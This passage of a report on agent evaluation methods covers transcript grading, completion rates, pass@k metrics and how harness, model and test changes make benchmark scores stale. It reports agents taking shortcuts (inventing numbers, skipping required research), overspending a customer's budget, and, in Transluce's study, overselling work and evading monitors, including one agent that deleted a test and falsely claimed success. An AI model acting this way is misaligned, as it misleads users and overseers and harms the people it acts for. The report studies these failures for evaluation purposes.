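Answers without proper research were far more common. GPT-5 flagged 45% of the successful AssistantBench trials because the agent had broken an instruction, for instance by naming the nearest bar and saying it had wheelchair access without checking any source. The researchers checked a sample of the flags by hand and found that about one in eight was wrong. Even allowing for those errors, a tester who required the research as well as the answer would have rejected more than a third of the successes.

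Agents took other shortcuts on CORE-Bench, where they are supposed to run a paper's code. One model guessed the results from prior knowledge, and another wrote invented numbers into the script after hitting errors. A grader that checks only the answer gives such guesses full credit when they happen to be right.

### Failures that get the same zero

The booking mistakes on the leaderboard didn't inflate the score, because a wrong booking gets zero. In one trial on τ-bench's airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 spent $2,010 when the customer's budget was $1,000, and charged it to the wrong payment method. In another, GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method. An agent that declines to book gets the same zero, even though it spends none of the customer's money.

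The published examples all come from the harness that the team later discarded because it leaked test examples. They show that these models can make such mistakes, but not how often they would make them in a sound harness. The team also discovered the leak by reading transcripts, after spending about $1,000 on the runs.

Transcripts can also reveal failures that were not the model's fault. In the leaderboard's data, between 40% and 56% of failed trials on three benchmarks ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing package. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't tell how many of those trials would otherwise have succeeded, and 28% of the successful trials on SciCode also ran into an obstacle. The figures can therefore help locate faults, but they don't measure how much those faults lowered scores.

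In other cases the task was clearly at fault. Anthropic reports that METR found several tasks where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that ignored the instruction did better than those that followed it and failed. On AssistantBench, the task instructions were to return a blank if agents couldn't find the answer, but the harness instructions were to return some text and set a flag. Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

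When a leading model never solves a task in many tries, Anthropic's engineers assume the task is probably faulty. This gives testers an easy way to choose which failures to read first.

### Finishing a trial properly

A tester can learn something about failures without reading whole transcripts by recording how each trial ends, as Zhang and colleagues did in *When Agents Fail*. The valid completion rate is the share of all trials that end normally, without crashing or running out of time, and leave something the grader can assess. It doesn't measure whether the work is correct.

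They analysed 52,168 trials on six benchmarks. Most came from four models in four harnesses: OpenCode, Codex, Pi and DeepAgents. The table shows some of the results. The SWE-bench rows cover the same 45 hard tasks that Liu and Han used, with four trials per task. ClawMark simulates several days of office work and gives partial credit.

| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Task score | Valid completion (%) |
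|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepAgents | 31.1 | 99.4 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | 32.2 | 99.4 |
| SWE-bench | MiniMax M3 | DeepAgents | 31.1 | 47.8 |
| SWE-bench | MiniMax M3 | OpenCode | 62.8 | 95.0 |
| ClawMark | Kimi K2.7 | OpenCode | 70.4 | 88.0 |
| ClawMark | Kimi K2.7 | DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53.3 |
| ClawMark | Kimi K2.7 | Codex | 12.0 | 100.0 |
| ClawMark | Kimi K2.7 | Pi | 11.9 | 99.3 |

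In DeepAgents, DeepSeek and MiniMax solved the same share of the SWE-bench tasks. DeepSeek almost always finished properly and submitted a patch that was usually wrong. MiniMax failed to finish properly in more than half of its trials, but when it did finish, its patch was right 53% of the time. A developer using DeepSeek would look for a better model, while one using MiniMax would look for the cause of the breakdowns. Moving to OpenCode doubled MiniMax's score and hardly changed DeepSeek's, which supports this reading, although the two harnesses differ in much more than how often they break down.

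On ClawMark, Kimi didn't always score higher in the harness where it finished more trials properly. It finished every trial in Codex and scored 12, while in DeepAgents it broke off nearly half the time and scored 59. The low score in Codex is probably because Kimi stopped after doing very little. It used about 173,000 tokens per trial there, compared with 3.2 million in OpenCode. It probably did very little in Pi too, where it used about 56,000.

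Zhang and colleagues also looked for trials in which Kimi wrote that it was about to act but sent no tool call. They found this in 41% of the Pi trials, 7% of the Codex trials and none of the others. Within each harness, the affected trials scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so the low scores must come mostly from something else.

The disagreement extends beyond ClawMark. Across all six benchmarks, Kimi most often had its highest task scores in OpenCode and its highest valid completion in Pi. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Codex led on task scores and OpenCode led on valid completion.

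A trial can also succeed without finishing properly. In 25 of the SWE-bench trials, the agent fixed the bug and then crashed or ran out of time. A programmer watching the agent could still use the fix, but a company running it unattended might discard the work as an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a score that counts only successes from valid completions. The overall order of the four harnesses is the same on this score, so valid completion is more useful for diagnosing failures than for ranking. It doesn't help when nearly every trial ends normally. On VitaBench, which simulates customer services, valid completion was at least 98% for every pairing, while success ranged from 23% to 51%.

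### One success in k tries, or k in a row

An average pass rate also doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. Anthropic describes two measures for this. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p, independently in each trial, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

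An agent that succeeds in 80% of trials has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 41% chance of succeeding all four times.

These formulas apply to one task at a time. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on any trial, while another always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 80%, but the first has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%, while the second scores 80% on both. Real agents fall in between. MiniMax in OpenCode averaged 62.8% on the hard SWE-bench tasks, which would give a pass@4 of 98% if all the tasks were equally hard for it, but it solved only 82% of them at least once in four trials.

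Testers should therefore calculate both measures from repeated trials of each task. If c of n trials succeeded, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six successes in eight trials, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

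The right measure depends on what happens after a failed attempt. A company whose agent answers customers needs pass^k, because each customer gets one attempt and expects the same service as the previous customer. *Claw-Eval* uses this kind of measure, ranking by tasks passed in all three trials. A programmer who takes the agent's first patch needs the average success rate, which equals pass@1. Pass@k suits work where a test suite, proof checker or similar tool can pick out a correct attempt. Without such a check, the user can't tell which of the k answers is right. Pass@k also suits tests of dangerous capabilities when an attacker can easily retry and needs to succeed only once.

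The choice of metric can change which harness looks better. On VitaBench, Kimi solved 72.0% of tasks at least once in Codex and 68.5% in OpenCode, but its average was higher in OpenCode, at 44.4% against 41.4%. Both gaps are small.

### The cost of reading transcripts

Few testers can read every transcript. The leaderboard's 21,730 trials produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, and Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts. At the prices they used, feeding all 2.5 billion tokens to GPT-5 once would cost about $3,100, or 8% of what the trials cost. This estimate is probably too high because the calls repeat much of their history, but each new question about the transcripts may require another pass.

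A small random sample is enough to find a common problem. If 71% of trials contain a shortcut, as in Liu and Han's online runs, a tester who reads five transcripts will miss it about once in 500 times. If 2% contain one, the tester needs to read about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Models that read transcripts also make mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of GPT-5's flags by hand on three benchmarks and found that 87% to 100% were correct. They did not measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because that would have meant searching long transcripts it had not flagged. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) points to a lack of public transcripts with trustworthy labels, which limits how testers can measure the accuracy of these models. METR released 10,919 agent transcripts to help fill the gap.

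False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of trials contain a shortcut, and a model catches nine in ten of them but also flags 2% of the honest trials. In 1,000 trials, it would flag 18 with shortcuts and about 20 honest ones, so a tester who rejected every flagged trial would reject more honest trials than ones with shortcuts.

Transcript grading can also penalize good work if it requires a particular sequence of tool calls, which Anthropic found too rigid. A short list of forbidden actions, such as fetching the published fix or charging another card, avoids most of this rigidity because the agent can still complete the task in any honest way. Anthropic advises testers to grade with programs where possible and models where necessary, to compare the models' verdicts with those of human experts, and to let model graders answer "Unknown" when they lack evidence.

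### Real sessions have no hidden tests

When people use coding agents for their own work, there is usually no hidden test to grade the outcome, so the transcript is often the main evidence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) describes how Transluce had language models read 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems.

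The models checked for overselling, in which the agent presents its work as more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens a review or monitoring process without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into production. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% severe monitor evasion, or roughly 90 sessions each.

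In one session, a user asked an agent to convert a set of tests. The agent couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted it, noted the deletion in its private reasoning and told the user that it had converted the tests. A benchmark like SWE-bench would miss the false report, because its grader ignores the agent's closing message. An agent that fails gets zero whether it admits the failure or claims success, but a false claim leaves the user with a problem they don't know about.

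At rates this low, false alarms could account for much of the total. Transluce designed its instructions to avoid false alarms in severe cases, and its own sessions provide a partial check. The models flagged at most 0.1% of those sessions (about 3,600) for either behaviour, so they raise few false alarms on sessions of that type, but SWE-chat sessions may be harder to judge.

The gap between the two sources also means that 2% isn't a general rate for coding agents. The rate may depend on the users, their projects and the models they choose. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

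## How a change to the product makes an earlier score stale

Even a carefully graded score describes an agent only as it was when it was tested. The score applies to one model, one version of the harness and one set of settings, such as the reasoning effort and the token limit. If the developer changes any of these, the score is still correct for the agent that was tested, but people are now using a different one.

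The settings can include the product's safety filters. Anthropic ran its published tests of Claude Opus 5.5 mostly at the highest effort level, with the filters on. When a filter interrupted a cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 completed it, and Claude Opus 5 did the same for biology tasks. Those scores could therefore change if Anthropic adjusted a filter, even if Opus 5.5 stayed the same.

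### Separating the model's gain from the harness's

Suppose a company tested its coding agent in spring and it solved 60% of the tasks. By autumn the company has switched to a new model, the vendor has updated the harness, and the agent solves 66%. With only these two scores, the company credits the new model with the 6-point gain. To separate the model's effect from the harness's, it would also need to run the old model with the new harness and the new model with the old harness.

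| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 65 |
| New model | 62 | 66 |

The new harness adds 5 points with the old model and 4 with the new one. The new model adds only 2 points in the old harness and 1 in the new one. On average, the harness accounts for 4.5 of the 6 points and the model for 1.5.

The harness term doesn't cancel here, because the harness changed along with the model:

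B(M₂, H₂) − B(M₁, H₁) = (m₂ − m₁) + (h₂ − h₁) + (i₂₂ − i₁₁) = 1.5 + 4.5 + 0.

The interaction terms cancel in any two-by-two table, so they don't affect this comparison, but they explain why the model adds 2 points in one harness and 1 in the other.

If the new model costs twice as much, the company is paying double for one extra point, since the old model would have reached 65%. A stale score can also understate a new model's gain. If the update had lowered scores by 5 points, a new model that was 6 points better would have seemed to add only one.

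Something similar happened with CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known security flaws. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it revised the older Opus 4.6's score from 66.6 to 73.8 because it had changed its harness parameters to draw out more of the model's hacking ability. Opus 4.7, for which Anthropic had experimented with reducing this ability during training, scored 73.1. That was 0.7 points below the revised score, but it would have appeared to be a 6.5-point gain if Anthropic had kept the old one.

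Sometimes a new model doesn't work in the product version used for earlier scores. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in restricted environments, used version 2.1.206 of Claude Code for all its original Claude runs. Claude Opus 5 came out afterwards, and that version failed before the model could return a usable response. The researchers ran Opus 5 in version 2.1.220 and kept the older models' scores because rerunning everything would have been expensive. Rerunning one older model in 2.1.220 would have given some idea of how much the version affected the scores.

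Even when the old harness runs the new model, the comparison may be unfair. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, so users should adjust their prompts and harnesses. It also splits text into tokens differently, so the same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The same token limit may therefore hold up to 26% less text than it did for Opus 4.6.

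### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The model weights were the same throughout.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

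Claude Code's harness normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, so that the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change that was meant to delete the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the new code deleted older reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

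On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. It shipped with Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, but also applied to older models. Anthropic removed it on 20 April after finding that it lowered code quality.

The changes overlapped, so a user who ran Opus 4.6 with the default settings had five different configurations in less than seven weeks.

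| Period in 2026 | Default effort for Opus 4.6 | Caching fault | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4 to 26 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 10 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 16 April | High | No | No |
| 16 to 20 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

A Claude Code score from February was a poor baseline for most of this period. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API with a different harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, didn't have this problem, because none of the changes affected the API.

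### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, along with much shorter delays. Anthropic expected users to prefer that trade, but they didn't. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that internal testing failed to catch any of the three problems, which is too strong for the effort setting.

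Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the caching fault. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. A benchmark trial starts clean and runs without a break, so even repeated runs of SWE-bench could have missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

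Idle sessions are common for some users, although Anthropic describes them as a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. He would have learned little about the product he was using from a baseline measured on fresh sessions.

Several weeks of testing showed no sign of harm from the brevity instruction. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

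A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means 3 points on a test as noisy as SWE-bench Verified, then by the formula given earlier, detecting it four times out of five takes about four runs of each version, or 4,000 trials in total. More runs wouldn't help if the instruction didn't harm performance on the tasks in the test, which may be why the original evaluations showed no drop.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the same build as the public instead of one for testing new features. Changes that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a waiting period.

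These measures should catch more faults before release, but outsiders still can't tell from them when a published score has gone stale. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected to Anthropic changing the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and asked the company to at least announce such changes.

### Faults below the harness

A baseline can also go stale when neither the model nor the harness has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August and September 2025 in the systems that run the model and return its output.

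- From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a change in how Anthropic spread the load made it much worse, and 16% of requests went astray in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout to its own platforms on 16 September.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. It affected three models, and Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.
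- Also in late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. Anthropic confirmed the problem for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models. It withdrew the code for Haiku on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

In the notation used earlier, these faults affected the step yₜ ~ M(cₜ), in which the model produces an output. The caching fault of 2026 affected the step that builds the next context, cₜ₊₁. A tester who stays on an old version of the harness to keep a baseline valid could therefore avoid a new caching fault, but not a server that picks the wrong tokens.

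An agent is also more exposed to such faults than a model answering single questions. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and each request is routed independently, a single question has a 0.8% chance of being affected, while a trial with 100 model calls has a 55% chance of at least one misrouted call. But follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so fewer trials would have been affected, and those would have had many misrouted calls.

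Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a few bad tokens may not stop it from finishing a task. Anthropic also acknowledged relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

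### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Both accounts describe faults that a developer found and considered serious enough to explain, so they don't show how much ordinary updates change an agent. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* by testing successive releases of a harness with the same model.

They first counted how often five open harnesses released new versions between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Google's Gemini CLI 10.3, Alibaba's Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. The code editor VS Code averaged 0.8. The counts probably include previews and nightly builds, because Qwen Code's total is 288 and the researchers identified fewer than 50 stable releases. Ordinary users therefore see fewer updates than these rates suggest, but a harness may still change every few days.

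The main experiment tested 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code with an open Qwen model, which ran on the researchers' own server so that no provider could change it during the study. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a ten-minute limit per task, for 3,500 trials in total.

The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with an average of 30.5%. One of the earliest releases scored highest. Later releases tended to score slightly higher, but the rank correlation between release order and score was only 0.21 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

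Token use did rise clearly, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Ben Sghaier and colleagues call this nearly double, although it is an increase of 71%. They attribute it to instructions and tool descriptions that were 8% longer and to 18% more exchanges with the model. Those two changes probably can't explain all of it. Input grows roughly with the square of the number of exchanges, so 18% more exchanges would add about 40%. The rest may come from longer tool results or a few very long trials.

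The paper gives conflicting figures for some releases. For example, it puts the increase in tokens in version 0.1.5 at 52% in one place and 139% in another. The trend across all 35 releases is therefore better evidence than the paper's case studies of single updates.

### What 50 tasks can't rule out

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the updates on success. The 95% interval around the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.51, so the data are compatible with a slight decline or a fairly steady improvement. The time limit may also have hidden some progress, since later releases took more turns and could have run out of time more often.

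Comparing individual releases is harder still. The two runs of each release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which the researchers take as evidence that differences between releases are real. But at that rate, with 50 tasks and two runs per release, chance alone gives the gap between two releases a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Two releases would have to differ by about 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A fault that lowered the score by 3 points, like the one Anthropic found, would usually go unnoticed.

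Some of the variation is probably real. If all 35 releases were equally good, chance would typically put the best and worst scores about 10 points apart, but the observed range was 16. So a tester's baseline could be several points off if it came from an unusually good or bad release, even though there was no clear trend.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also identify the two parts of the harness that were riskiest to change: the code that formats requests to the model and reads its replies, and the code that manages the context. Changes to security features and extensions looked safer.

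This ranking is tentative. The researchers compared ten components on nine kinds of change and three outcomes, for up to 270 combinations in each of two analyses. About 13 of 270 would be significant at the 5% level by chance, but they list only 5 in one analysis and 6 in the other. They say they corrected for this, but their p-values match uncorrected ones. The ranking is still plausible, because those two components control what text the model receives. Anthropic traced its caching fault to the same area, where context management meets the programming interface.

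Qwen Code had more than 300 unit tests, plus integration and end-to-end tests, but none of them measured how many benchmark tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used. Every harmful update the researchers describe had passed all the automatic checks. Those checks can show that a search tool returns the right lines, but they can't show that the agent now searches twice as often.

### When new tools make old tasks harder

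*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's old score remains a safe minimum when the developer only adds to its harness. A developer who only adds tools might expect this, since the agent can still do everything it could before. The study used 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one with simulated office systems and one covering many kinds of professional work. Separate experiments expanded the harness in stages by adding tools, written procedures called skills, or helper agents that a lead agent can assign work to.

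The most widely used tools come first and the specialised ones later. Each task enters at the first stage that has everything it needs, and the agent then attempts it again at later stages. By the final stage, on average, 89% of the tools are irrelevant to a given task. The agent keeps no memory between stages, so only the harness changes.

The main measure is called backward transfer. Let P(t, i) be the success rate at stage t on the tasks that entered at stage i, let nᵢ be the number of those tasks, and let T be the final stage. Then

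backward transfer = Σ nᵢ · [P(T, i) − P(i, i)] / Σ nᵢ,

where the sums leave out the tasks that entered at the final stage. Suppose 40 tasks enter at stage 1 and the agent's success on them falls from 50% to 40% by the end, while 60 tasks enter at stage 2 and success on them rises from 30% to 35%. Backward transfer is then (40 × −10 + 60 × 5)/100, or −1 point. The measure includes tasks that the agent failed at first, so chance failures and chance successes tend to cancel out.

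Ke and colleagues report the result as a relative change. In the worst cases without any memory or other adaptation, success on earlier tasks fell by 5.3% after they added tools, 4.0% after they added skills and 34.7% after they added helper agents. (A figure at the start of the paper gives larger drops, of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%.)

The 34.7% relative fall is small in absolute terms. It comes from Codex running GPT-5 on tasks where its overall success rate was only about 4% to 5%. If the starting rate was 5%, the fall is 1.7 points, or fewer than two tasks in a hundred. The overall rates also varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so this result is weak evidence of a large effect.

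The researchers found a likely cause on the office tasks. When the agent stopped solving a task, it had often stopped calling helpers that it used when it succeeded. Less often, the new helpers had distracted it. The set of helpers it called changed by 25% on tasks it no longer solved, compared with 13% on tasks it still solved.

Extra tools can also raise the average score. On the office tasks, GPT-5 in a simple ReAct loop solved 26.0% when it had only the tools each task required and 30.2% when it had the whole collection available at that stage. Its token use rose from 27 million to 76 million. A tester who tracked only the average would have seen an improvement but missed the higher token use and any tasks the agent could no longer do.

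Some agents also change without a release, because they save notes from earlier tasks. On the same office tasks, a memory system called MemToolAgent raised GPT-5's success rate from 30.2% to 38.6%. On the other benchmark, the rate was 10.1% with memory and 12.2% without it. A baseline for an agent with memory therefore also has to include a record of what the memory contained.

### Average scores, costs and rare failures

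Liu and Han found that mature harnesses score about equally well, which suggests that an old average may still be roughly right after an update. If switching from Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent barely changes the average, updating from one good version of Claude Code to the next probably won't change it much either. The Qwen Code results fit this view, since the share of tasks solved showed no clear trend over 35 releases.

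Some harness changes affect scores more, though. Anthropic's new harness parameters raised Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on CyberGym. *Evo-Harness* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's experience into reusable skills, and reports that it raised the same model from 62.9% to 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 63.7% to 67.0% on SWE-bench Lite. Both harness changes were deliberate attempts at improvement rather than routine updates. An old average is therefore safer to rely on after a series of small fixes than after a redesign.

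The acceptable error depends on what the baseline is for. A company can ignore a shift of 2 points if it only wants to know whether an agent solves about half its bugs, but not if it is choosing between successive models, whose scores may differ by no more than that, as in the two-by-two example.

Costs need to be remeasured much sooner. A company that used the first nine releases of Qwen Code to budget for the latest one would have underestimated its token use by about 40%. The caching fault in Claude Code may also have raised usage, because each request after the deletion could not reuse the stored copy of the prompt. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

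Rare failures are the hardest to track. A tester needs about 2,300 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a serious failure has risen from 1% to 2% of trials. Even that many would not have revealed the caching fault, because none of the trials would have included an hour's pause. For faults like that one, a few trials that imitate real use are more useful than thousands more benchmark trials.

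## How a change to the test makes an earlier score stale, and how to link old and new results

A score can also go out of date while the agent stays the same, because testers change their tests. They repair faulty tasks, add harder ones, move to new software and correct their statistics. A difference between scores from before and after such a change may look like progress or decline in the agent.

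### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR changed much of the test it uses to estimate time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. Only 102 tasks carried over unchanged, less than half of the new set. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed humans on only five of these and estimated the rest.

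METR also moved its trials from Vivaria, a platform it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had an old estimate. It left out some because they were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the code that handles tool calls. It left out others because they had been far behind the best models at release and so were unlikely to affect the trend. The table shows the seven models for which METR lists both estimates, in minutes, with 95% intervals rounded to whole minutes.

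| Model | Old estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4–16) | 3.6 (2–8) | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (3–10) | 3.5 (2–7) | −35% |

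All but one of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, and the exception is only just outside. That is an easy check to pass, though, because the intervals show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and many of the tasks were the same.

The pattern of the changes matters more than their size, because the weakest models' time horizons went down and the stronger models' went up, which makes the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. A 21% shorter doubling time means a 26% higher growth rate, though METR describes the change as 20% faster progress.

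For the trend since 2019, METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this is only limited reassurance because the older models' estimates were not updated. If the new test had lowered them as it lowered GPT-4's, the long trend would have become steeper too.

METR checked how much of the change came from the platform by running five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of them on the new tasks in both. For o3, this gives a complete two-by-two table of task set and platform, with values in minutes.

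| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's estimate by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% with the old tasks and raised it by 3% with the new ones. METR concludes that the platform explains a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose four estimates are all between 56 and 59 minutes, but not those for GPT-4o. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's estimate fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, about as much as it fell when METR changed only the tasks.

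The new test soon needed replacing as well. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the expanded set nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solved most of it. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. The update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take humans far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

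### The same trials with a different formula

A score can change even when nobody runs a new trial. METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat and gave strong models too long a horizon. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, as METR (2026) explains.

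The curve can give odd results for a model near the limit of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, despite failing a few tasks that take humans less than 15 minutes. When METR counted those failures as successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to fit failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, mostly because this removed a handful of optimisation tasks on which the model did very well.

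Changing the formula affects trends less than single estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

A change of formula is also the easiest kind of change to handle. If the tester has kept the result of every trial, they can apply the new formula to those results without running the old models again, even if the models are no longer available.

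### Memory limits on the test machines

Agents run programs, so they can do better on a computer with more memory or processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, after the company noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of its trials failed because of container errors. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it went over that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

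Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The results fall into two stages:

- Between the strict limit and three times the recommended amounts, container errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of trials, but the success rate didn't change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway.
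- Between three times the recommended amounts and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but successes rose by almost 4 points. Agents could now use methods that needed more memory.

Over the whole range, the success rate rose by 6 points (p < 0.01). A tester who switched between two runs to a cloud service that provides more computing resources could easily mistake a gain like that for an improvement in the model.

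The limits can also favour some models over others. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any code of their own. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times at each memory level, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. If reruns flip 13% of outcomes, as Liu and Han found on their hard tasks, chance alone would give this difference a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so this is moderate evidence of an effect.

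Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the container, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know the setups matched. Its engineers have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when demand is high, but they haven't measured this.

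### Websites, interfaces and leaks

Tests that use the live web change whenever the web does. When other researchers saved copies of the pages behind BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, they found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible, as Zhu and colleagues report. Zhu and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on three web questions, once on the live web and once on pages saved when the questions were written. It answered all three correctly from the saved pages and none from the live web:

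- A question asked for China's richest billionaire in April 2025. The live search returned an outdated summary with the wrong name.
- Another asked for the current headmaster of an English school. The school's website now blocked automated visitors. The agent had come across the right name but couldn't confirm it, and ran out of steps.
- The third depended on the home town of a martial arts champion. The live search ranked his birthplace first, while the answer key used the city where he had made his career.

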